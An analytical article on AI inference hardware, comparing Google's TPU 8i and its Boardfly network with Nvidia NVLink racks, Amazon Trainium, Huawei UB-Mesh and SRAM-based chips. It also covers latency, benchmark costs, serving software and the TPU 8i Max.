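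Engineers usually call the NVL72 a one-hop network because data crosses one switch. The same route has two hops if each link counts as a hop, as it does for the torus and Boardfly. Neither count determines the delay, since a switch and a TPU's router take different amounts of time to forward a packet, and the sending and receiving chips add their own delays.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball wrote in July 2026 that NVLink latency on Blackwell was "multiple times higher" than on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. They also describe counted writes, an improvement in Rubin that reduces the number of messages two GPUs have to exchange to complete a transfer.

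This can matter more than the number of hops. Suppose a GPU sends its data, waits for confirmation and then sends a signal that the data is ready. If each crossing of the network takes a microsecond, the transfer takes three microseconds on a one-hop network. If the receiving chip can detect that the data is complete without these extra messages, the transfer needs only one crossing. In the same three microseconds, the data could then travel three hops at one microsecond each, or 30 hops at 0.1 microseconds each.

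In September, Ibarra and colleagues claimed that a TPU torus often beats Nvidia's switch on small expert-parallel messages, but they gave no message sizes, chip counts or times. They promised results from a benchmark called CollectiveX. Its developers were still testing it in June, when Oseltamivir (2026) proposed a first version in *CollectiveX* that ran communication tests from the GPU libraries NCCL and DeepEP. The promised TPU comparison had apparently not appeared by early December.

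The claim is plausible, because Nvidia's engineers found that fixed overheads took up most of the time in small expert exchanges on NVLink. It probably refers to Ironwood and Blackwell, the chips compared in the September article. It may not hold for Rubin, where counted writes remove some of the overhead.

If the claim is right, there are two possible reasons a torus could beat a single switch. Each hop may take very little time, perhaps nearer to 0.1 microseconds than to one, in which case the nine hops that Boardfly removes from the longest route would save less than a microsecond per exchange. Or the GPUs' fixed delays may be so long that the torus is faster even with slow hops. Only measurements at several distances on the same TPU network could show which explanation is right.

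### Amazon's Trainium network

Like Google, Amazon has moved away from the torus for inference. SemiAnalysis describes the network of Trainium2, Amazon's earlier AI chip, as a 4 × 4 × 4 torus. Its successor, Trainium3, uses switches. Amazon's documentation, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, lists two versions of the Trainium3 system, called an UltraServer, one with 64 chips and one with 144.

AWS calls the connection between the chips "all-to-all". The chips reach one another through a switch called NeuronSwitch-v1, not through a separate cable for each pair, which would take 143 links per chip in the larger version. AWS says it made the change for mixture-of-experts models and token-by-token inference. As on NVLink, a chip in an expert exchange can send each token towards its destination without using the links of other chips in between.

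The 144-chip UltraServer has 20 terabytes of HBM, about the same as an NVL72, but spreads it over twice as many chips. Kimi K3's weights would therefore need 11 Trainium3 chips instead of six Rubins. The UltraServer's combined memory bandwidth is 706 TB/s, about half the NVL72's 1,400 TB/s.

Amazon says the new system has a quarter of the latency of the Trainium2 version, and Converge Digest reports chip-to-chip latency under 10 microseconds. If each hop took one microsecond, Boardfly's longest route would take seven microseconds. The two figures may not be comparable, because Amazon's is only an upper limit and could include software delays. Still, a route through switches is not necessarily faster than one through six other chips.

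Amazon plans a much larger network for Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027. According to 智东西's report from Amazon's December conference, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), up to 1,152 chips will share one fast network, with twice the link bandwidth of Trainium3. Boardfly connects the same number of chips, though its wiring may differ. Nvidia also reaches 1,152 with 16 racks of 72 chips each.

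### Huawei's UB-Mesh

Huawei's UB-Mesh, a 2025 design, links chips directly, as a torus does, but uses many more links. Each rack has 64 chips in an 8 × 8 grid. Each chip is linked to the seven others in its row and the seven others in its column, while a torus would link it only to its neighbours. Data therefore needs at most two hops to cross the rack, compared with up to six in a 64-chip torus.

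Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 chips. The racks are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, with the same kind of full connection along each row and column, so a route has at most one step in each of four dimensions. Steps between racks also pass through small switches that combine the links of several chips, which means they aren't directly comparable to Boardfly's hops.

The grid has two equally short routes between most pairs of chips in a rack, one along the row first and one along the column first. Huawei's routing can use several paths at once, which helps with mixture-of-experts traffic when tokens are unevenly distributed.

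The additional links also reduce forwarding. In an even all-to-all in one rack, each link in the grid carries traffic for eight pairs of chips in each direction, compared with 32 in the torus. Each link would have less bandwidth, because the same total per chip would be split among 14 links instead of six. With a TPU 8i's bandwidth, each chip could still send about 690 gigabytes per second on the 8 × 8 grid, compared with 400 on the torus.

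The rack needs more wiring than a torus of the same size, with 448 direct links between chips instead of 192. Huawei designed UB-Mesh mainly for training, in which most data travels a short distance, and it gives chips in the same rack more bandwidth than distant ones. An expert exchange over the whole pod would benefit less from this design, since 15 of every 16 messages would leave the rack.

### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

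Groq and Cerebras, both founded about a decade ago, tried to remove the wait for memory instead. They built very large chips filled with SRAM and used no HBM. Groq's chips were about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Cerebras made a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, so data that would otherwise travel between chips can stay on the wafer.

Groq's design also makes timing predictable. In an ordinary processor, data may be in fast or slow memory, so the time to fetch it varies. SemiAnalysis explains that Groq used a single level of SRAM so that the compiler knows how long every operation will take. The compiler can then schedule operations in advance and overlap them closely. A mixture-of-experts model probably fits this approach less well than a dense model because its traffic is less predictable.

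The main difficulty is capacity. According to Hashrate Index, the current Groq 3 chip has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at about 80 TB/s. At that speed, it can read its entire memory in about 6 microseconds, but storing Kimi K3's weights would take almost 3,000 such chips. Ma and Patterson write that large language models "soon overwhelmed on-chip SRAM capacity" and that both companies later had to add external DRAM, the slower type of memory used in HBM.

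Using SRAM therefore doesn't always reduce communication. A model that fits on one wafer avoids the network between chips, but one spread over 3,000 small chips relies heavily on it. If each of 120 exchanges took one microsecond, they would take 120 microseconds per token, 20 times as long as the small chips take to read the weights. On a Rubin rack, where reading the weights takes 1.1 milliseconds, the same exchanges would take only a tenth of the step.

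TPU 8i resembles these chips in its SRAM, although it also has 288 gigabytes of HBM. It has 384 megabytes of SRAM, about three quarters as much as a Groq 3, and StorageReview's estimate of the SRAM's speed is similar to the Groq 3's. The HBM lets a few chips hold a large model, but reads are slower for whatever doesn't fit in the SRAM.

Newer systems combine the two memories by using separate chips. Nvidia added Groq's technology to its range after a deal that Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, puts at $20 billion, and it sells racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside the NVL72. In December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR, which Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, describe as an SRAM-based chip for low-latency decode. The system pairs it with the existing Trainium3, according to Amazon's *亚马逊发布更快的AI推理芯片Trainium3SR，并公布Trainium、Graviton和Nitro系列新进展*.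 Operators get fast reads without fitting everything in SRAM, but they must buy two kinds of chip and move data between them.

Amazon designed a model called Ergo together with this system. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. 智东西 reports a speed of 2,200 tokens per second, or one every 0.45 milliseconds. On a TPU 8i pod, the exchanges in the 60-layer example would take 0.84 milliseconds per token. Without speculative decoding, this alone would limit one user to about 1,200 tokens per second, however fast the memory was. If each hop took 0.1 microseconds, the limit would rise to about 12,000.

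Ordinary GPUs can also reach high speeds without special memory. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, decoding software that reaches about 500 tokens per second per user on these GPUs. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for fast versions of their models. Software can therefore make GPUs much faster before their memory or network becomes the limit.

### More memory on each chip

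The stacked flash memory that Ma and Patterson recommend would let a model run on far fewer chips. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, versus 48 for the HBM4 stack in their comparison, and both would deliver about 1.6 TB/s.

A chip with eight such stacks, the number of HBM stacks on a Rubin, could hold all of Kimi K3's weights. It would not have to exchange expert data with other chips, so it would not need Boardfly or NVLink within a step. But if a batch used every expert, reading the weights would take about 0.11 seconds per step, roughly 100 times as long as on a full NVL72. To generate answers faster, an operator would still have to split the weights across more chips and connect them with a fast network.

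Flash also wears out with repeated writes, and each read takes microseconds to start. Ma and Patterson therefore suggest using it for weights and for reference material that rarely changes, such as a code database. The KV cache would stay in ordinary HBM.

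## Measured performance, cost and availability

For what TPU 8i achieves in use, Google published three headline figures in April 2026. All three are Google's own.

| Claim | Where it applies | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 percent better latency | Communication-intensive workloads | Not stated, presumably a torus |
| Up to 80 percent more performance per dollar | Particularly large MoE models at low latency | Ironwood |
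| Up to twice the performance per watt | Not stated | Ironwood |

The table is based on Gupta and Mugazambi. On the same day, Vahdat gave the 80 percent figure without "up to" and wrote that businesses could serve nearly twice as many customers at the same cost. By November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, applied the figure only to low-latency inference with large MoE models. Operators with dense models or very large batches will probably see a smaller gain.

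Google has not disclosed the model, number of chips, batch size or number format behind these figures. It is also unclear whether a "dollar" means Google's cost of running the chip or the price a customer pays. ITPro reports that Google "recorded" the latency improvement, which suggests a measurement, but the result could have come from real chips or a simulator.

"50 percent better latency" could mean that an exchange takes half as long, or that it is 1.5 times as fast, which would cut the time by a third. At a microsecond per hop, the earlier formula for small messages limits the fixed delay to about two microseconds in the first case and about 11 in the second. The second meaning fits better with the fixed delay of roughly five microseconds on TPU v5e.

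### How much of the gain comes from Boardfly

Google credits Boardfly with the latency improvement, but other changes may have contributed. Suppose a small exchange on 1,024 Ironwood chips takes 36 microseconds, 16 for the hops and 20 for fixed delays. On TPU 8i, Boardfly cuts the hop time to 7 microseconds. If the CAE also cuts the fixed delays to 11, the exchange takes 18 microseconds. Google could then report a 50 percent improvement, although Boardfly accounts for only 9 of the 18 microseconds saved.

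Performance per dollar depends on even more changes, including faster and larger memory, more SRAM, twice the link bandwidth and native FP4. The number format alone could account for the whole 80 percent gain. If Google ran a model in FP4 on TPU 8i and in FP8 on Ironwood, each weight would take up half as much memory on the new chip. TPU 8i's HBM is also 17 percent faster, so it could read the weights 2.3 times as fast. For decode steps that consist mostly of reading weights, TPU 8i could cost 30 percent more than Ironwood and still deliver 80 percent more tokens per dollar, with no gain from the network. If both chips used FP4 weights, TPU 8i would read them only 17 percent faster.

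Network delay affects cost because an operator who promises users a certain speed can use the time saved to serve more of them. In the earlier example with 60 layers on 1,024 chips, at one microsecond per hop, the exchanges take 1.92 milliseconds per token on a plain torus and 0.84 milliseconds on Boardfly, which leaves more of each step for memory reads and arithmetic.

| Speed promised to each user | Time per token | Time left, torus | Time left, Boardfly | Increase |
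|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | 10 ms | 8.1 ms | 9.2 ms | 13% |
| 200 tokens per second | 5 ms | 3.1 ms | 4.2 ms | 35% |
| 300 tokens per second | 3.3 ms | 1.4 ms | 2.5 ms | 76% |

If most of the remaining time goes to reading the users' KV caches, the number of users can grow by about the same percentage. This fits Google's remark that performance per dollar improves most at low-latency targets. But at 0.1 microseconds per hop, even the fastest service in the table gains only 3 percent.

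The claimed performance per watt is even harder to attribute to Boardfly. Shorter routes should save some energy because data crosses fewer links. But Vahdat attributes the efficiency to other features, such as power management that adjusts to demand and network circuits on the same chip as the compute.

Google could measure how much Boardfly contributes to the performance gain by running the same model and software on TPU 8i chips connected first as a torus and then as Boardfly. This may be possible, since TPU 8i supports several topologies. Kushnir and colleagues came closest to such a test with a simulated comparison, but they did not publish the speed-up.

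### No TPU 8i results on InferenceX

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX is the public benchmark most likely to test TPU 8i. It had no TPU 8i results on 5 November 2026, when Shan and colleagues listed the chips it covers. The list included Ironwood, Nvidia's Rubin NVL72, AMD's chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño, and chips from SambaNova and Amazon were to follow. The best available substitute is a set of results for Ironwood that Ibarra and colleagues published in September, which were the first Ironwood results from outside Google.

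InferenceX measures the trade-off between a chip's total output and the speed each user gets, so a cost per token means little without that speed.

The September tests used Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, in FP8, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The same chips ran prefill and decode, an arrangement called aggregated serving, and no system used speculative decoding. Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood with B200 and B300, two GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, under the same conditions.

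| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Mean wait for the first token with 256 simultaneous requests | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

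At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood cost 19 percent less than B200 and 34 percent less than B300. It was cheaper mainly because it cost less per hour; the Nvidia GPUs produced more tokens per chip across most of the range. Ironwood's users waited longest for the first token in the high-load test, and B200 was cheaper at median response times of around 30 seconds.

The dollar figures use SemiAnalysis's estimate of a large AI company's cost to buy and run the chips. Rental prices would give different results. SemiAnalysis estimates Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour. At this lower cost, Ironwood's lead over B200 at 20 tokens per second per user grows from 50 to 77 percent, which implies a cost of about $1.21 per chip-hour for an outside buyer.

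At that rate, a million tokens cost about 3.6 cents when each user gets 20 tokens per second. Serving each user five times as fast costs about five times as much per token, so a chip that makes faster serving less expensive could save operators a lot of money.

The cost figures include both prompt and generated tokens. In these tests, eight of every nine tokens were prompt tokens, and prefill hardly benefits from fewer hops. A reasoning model with a short prompt and a long answer would spend far more of its time on decode and cost more per token.

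The tests are also weak evidence of how large networks perform. Ibarra and colleagues describe spreading the model over eight logical devices. Each Ironwood chip counts as two, so one copy of the model needs only four chips. In a 2 × 2 arrangement, no chip is more than two hops from another. A copy on four TPU 8i chips would fit on one board and never use Boardfly's copper or optical links.

SemiAnalysis is independent of Google, but Google's engineers tuned the software for these tests, and SemiAnalysis thanks them by name. Nvidia's engineers also tune their software for the benchmark, so the results show roughly what each company's specialists can achieve, and an ordinary customer might do worse.

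### Nvidia's larger system

Ibarra and colleagues also compared Ironwood with the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The rack used disaggregated serving, in which one pool of chips runs prefill and another runs decode. Separating the phases keeps long prompts from interrupting users already receiving answers, and lets an operator tune each pool separately. Ironwood used the same chips for both phases because Google hadn't finished optimising disaggregated serving for outside users.

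Ironwood was competitive at low and high response times, but in the middle range the Nvidia rack delivered about 30 percent more performance per dollar. This comparison used Google's internal cost for Ironwood, so the gap would be wider for an outside buyer. The comparison also does not separate the effects of the hardware from those of the serving method.

By November, disaggregated serving worked on Ironwood for at least one model. Shan and colleagues report results from AgentX, an open-source benchmark of coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). With separate prefill and decode pools, Ironwood delivered more tokens per dollar than GB300 on Qwen3.5 at every speed when both used FP8. It also at least matched GB300 running in FP4. Nvidia then assigned a team to improve its FP4 result, but its first new submission still delivered fewer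 tokens per dollar than Ironwood at most speeds.

The November results covered three other models. On Kimi K3, with four-bit weights, Ironwood was competitive with the GB300 rack and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as GB200, B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X. It was also competitive on Muse Spark Open, a Meta model designed with GPUs in mind. On GLM-5.2, Nvidia's chips running in FP4 were still cheaper than Ironwood in FP8, although FP4 reduced the model's accuracy.

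Ironwood's hardware did not change between September and November. The two benchmarks used different workloads, so comparing them doesn't show how much the software improved, but disaggregated serving removed a major limitation. The first outside results for TPU 8i may similarly reflect unfinished software as much as Boardfly.

Ibarra and colleagues "strongly believe" that TPU 8i with Boardfly will compete with Nvidia's Rubin NVL72, mainly because TPU 8i has native FP4, which Ironwood lacks. They have not been able to test TPU 8i yet, but they plan to compare Google's and Nvidia's chips in FP4 when they can.

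### What an 80 percent gain would do to the cost

If TPU 8i delivered 80 percent more tokens per dollar in the September test, the cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user would fall from $0.181 to about $0.10, less than half of B200's $0.222. A 20 percent gain would lower the cost to $0.15, and a 50 percent gain would lower it to $0.12.

The $0.10 figure assumes that Google's best case, large MoE models at low latency, applies to a test that may not resemble it. Qwen3.5 is a fairly large MoE model, but 100 tokens per second per user may not be fast enough to show most of TPU 8i's advantage. The test also used FP8, while Google's figure may depend on FP4. With one copy of the model on four chips, the shorter routes between distant chips would not help.

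The hourly cost of TPU 8i matters just as much. If it costs the same as Ironwood, each chip has to produce 1.8 times as many tokens to reach $0.10, or 2.3 times as many if it costs 30 percent more. Google had not published a price for TPU 8i by mid-November, and SemiAnalysis keeps its cost model behind a paywall.

Ironwood has also improved since Google made the comparison. Much of the software in the September and November tests is newer than the April announcement. If some of these improvements don't work on TPU 8i, the gap between the two chips will be smaller than 80 percent until Google develops TPU 8i equivalents.

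### The software for Boardfly

According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the JAX, PyTorch or Keras code that runs on Ironwood also runs on the new generation. Developers write models with the JAX and PyTorch libraries, or with Keras, a simpler interface to such libraries. XLA, Google's compiler, turns this code into instructions for the chips. On TPU 8i, it also has to handle Boardfly's wiring and coordinate the CAE.

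For example, the developer's code for an all-reduce specifies only a sum over all the chips. On a torus, the software can pass partial sums around the rings. On Boardfly, it would make more sense to add the values on each board first, then within each group, and send only the group totals over the optical links. The model's code stays the same, but its speed depends on how well XLA schedules these steps.

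XLA isn't enough on its own, because the most heavily used operations often rely on kernels, short programs that engineers write by hand for a particular chip. Google's language for writing them is Pallas. Several of the kernels that made Ironwood competitive use its SparseCores, which TPU 8i doesn't have. One of these kernels gathers the tokens for each expert into a continuous block while the TensorCores run the experts. Throughput rose by 12 percent after engineers improved this kernel's memory reads and divided its work differently.

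Google will have to replace such kernels on TPU 8i. One Ironwood method might carry over more easily. For small batches, it uses the matrix unit to sort tokens by multiplying them with matrices of zeros and ones. This raised Ironwood's throughput by 7.3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and 5.1 percent with 128.

Tuning can matter as much as new hardware. On Ironwood, one attention kernel processed the KV cache in blocks so large that they left little SRAM for loading the next block in advance. Smaller blocks increased decode throughput by 49 percent on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In another case, rearranging the cache doubled its usable space. With 128 simultaneous requests, throughput rose by 16.5 percent and the median wait for the first token fell by 95 percent, because requests no longer queued for memory.

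The shape of a model also affects how much tuning it needs. Ironwood's matrix unit works on blocks of 256 by 256 numbers, and XLA pads smaller blocks with zeros. A model whose attention works on vectors of 128 numbers can use at most half of the unit's capacity during that step, and one with vectors of 64 can use at most a quarter. According to Ibarra and colleagues, models that fit well take weeks to prepare, while others first need new kernels. Google writes in its guide to running Qwen3.5 on Ironwood that engineering teams no longer have time to spend months on each new model family, so it optimises building blocks that many models share.

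### What outside users were missing

Google's internal teams have their own serving software. Outside customers mostly want to use vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs that group requests into batches, manage the KV cache and run the model. Both were originally built around PyTorch and Nvidia's GPUs.

vLLM and SGLang needed extra software to run on TPUs. vLLM's first TPU prototype used PyTorch/XLA, which collected a model's operations so that XLA could compile them together. In the next version, a layer called TorchAX translated PyTorch models into JAX operations if the models had no JAX version. SGLang had a separate JAX version. New models and features often needed extra work before they ran on TPUs. TorchTPU, Google's replacement, lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device, like a GPU. XLA still compiles the model and engineers can still add Pallas kernels, but vLLM and SGLang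 can reuse more of their existing code.

TorchTPU was in private beta in early September. By mid-November, Google Cloud described it as open source and listed packages that connect it to vLLM and SGLang, alongside the older JAX versions.

In September, Ibarra and colleagues listed several features that outside users still lacked or that Google had not yet optimised:

| Feature | What it does | Situation in autumn 2026 |
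|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | Checks several guessed tokens in one pass | First on the list of work still to do in September |
| Disaggregated serving | Runs prefill and decode on separate chips | In use for Qwen3.5 by November |
| KV-cache offloading | Moves cached data from HBM to host memory or other servers | Google was releasing its software in September |
| Support for more models | Provides fast kernels for each model's design | Four models tested on AgentX by November |

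Google had used disaggregated serving for Gemini for years, but began preparing it for use outside the company only a couple of months before September. Offloading the cache is especially useful for agents, because each new turn repeats most of the earlier conversation. If the system has kept the cache, it can skip most of the prefill.

Disaggregated serving and speculative decoding can both add to the load on Boardfly's links. TPU 8i therefore needs versions of both designed for its wiring, and results from Ironwood's torus don't show how well those versions will work.

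### Availability and customers

In April, Vahdat wrote that TPU 8i and TPU 8t would be generally available "later this year". In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page still listed both chips as "Coming soon", while Ironwood was generally available. It is unclear whether TPU 8i had become available by early December.

"Coming soon" refers to availability for customers. Google designed TPU 8i with Google DeepMind and may already use it for Gemini, but it hasn't named a model or service that runs on the chip.

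The customers that Google presents use older TPUs or unspecified ones. The April announcement mentions the trading firm Citadel Securities, but according to the product page, the firm's research system uses Ironwood. Google reports that the system runs workloads two to four times as fast at 30 percent lower cost. The same page lists Nuro, which develops driverless cars, and Lightricks, which makes video software, as companies that train their models on TPUs.

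Demand for TPUs in general is strong. In November, Vahdat counted nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, retailers and universities. Some of them can now install TPUs in their own data centres. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought outright, mainly for training. Shan and colleagues also name Meta, OpenAI and Oracle as customers. None of these commitments shows how many TPU 8i chips anyone has ordered.

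### TPU 8i Max

Google announced a larger version, TPU 8i Max, on 9 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* describes it as two TPU 8i chips in one package. Google says the Max has twice the TPU 8i's compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth, which gives the figures below.

| | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 compute | 10.1 petaflops | about 20.2 petaflops |
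| On-chip SRAM | 384 MB | 768 MB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | about 17.2 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | not stated |
| Network | Boardfly | not stated |
| Status in mid-November 2026 | Coming soon | Coming soon |

Dotson (2026) reports in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that the capacity of the high-bandwidth memory doubles, while Google mentions only its bandwidth. If each of the two chips keeps all its memory stacks, the package has 576 gigabytes.

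Google intends TPU 8i Max for very long contexts. According to Dotson, Google developed the system while extending the context window of Gemini, which can take in a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages of text. DeepSeek-V3 has a compact cache, which needs about 35 gigabytes for a million tokens. One TPU 8i takes 4.1 milliseconds to read that, and one TPU 8i Max takes about 2.0 milliseconds. The doubled SRAM could hold only about 2 percent of this cache, so the chip would still have to read most of it from HBM at every step.

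Two separate TPU 8i chips could read the same cache as fast as the larger package if each chip held half of it. The larger package saves space, since a rack of the same size can hold twice as much silicon. It could also reduce network traffic, because its two halves can presumably exchange data inside the package rather than over an ICI link.

The doubling brings Google closer to Nvidia without requiring a newer kind of memory. TPU 8i Max has about 78 percent of the 22 TB/s of HBM bandwidth that Tom's Hardware gives for a Rubin GPU, or about 90 percent of Nvidia's newer, lower figure of 19.2 TB/s. It has only about 40 percent of Rubin's FP4 compute for inference. Google hasn't published a price, so we can't yet compare the chips per dollar.

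Google also hasn't explained how TPU 8i Max connects to other packages. Tom's Hardware lists the network as "Not stated" for TPU 8i Max and as Boardfly for TPU 8tx, which Google announced the same day. Boardfly is the obvious candidate because TPU 8i already uses it, and Google could fit the new package into a Boardfly network in two ways.

Each package could replace one chip. A full pod would then have 1,152 packages containing 2,304 TPU 8i chips, doubling its compute while keeping the longest route between packages at seven hops. But Google does not list link bandwidth among the things it doubled. If a package has only the 2.4 terabytes per second of a single TPU 8i, each of its two chips gets half as much bandwidth as before. Large expert exchanges would slow down, while long-context requests that spend most of their time on memory reads would be affected less.

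Alternatively, each of the two chips could keep its own place in the network. A board of four chips would then need only two packages, and a full pod would need 576. Each chip would keep its link bandwidth, and the connection inside the package could replace one of the links on the board. The pod would have no more compute than an ordinary TPU 8i pod but would fill about half as many racks.
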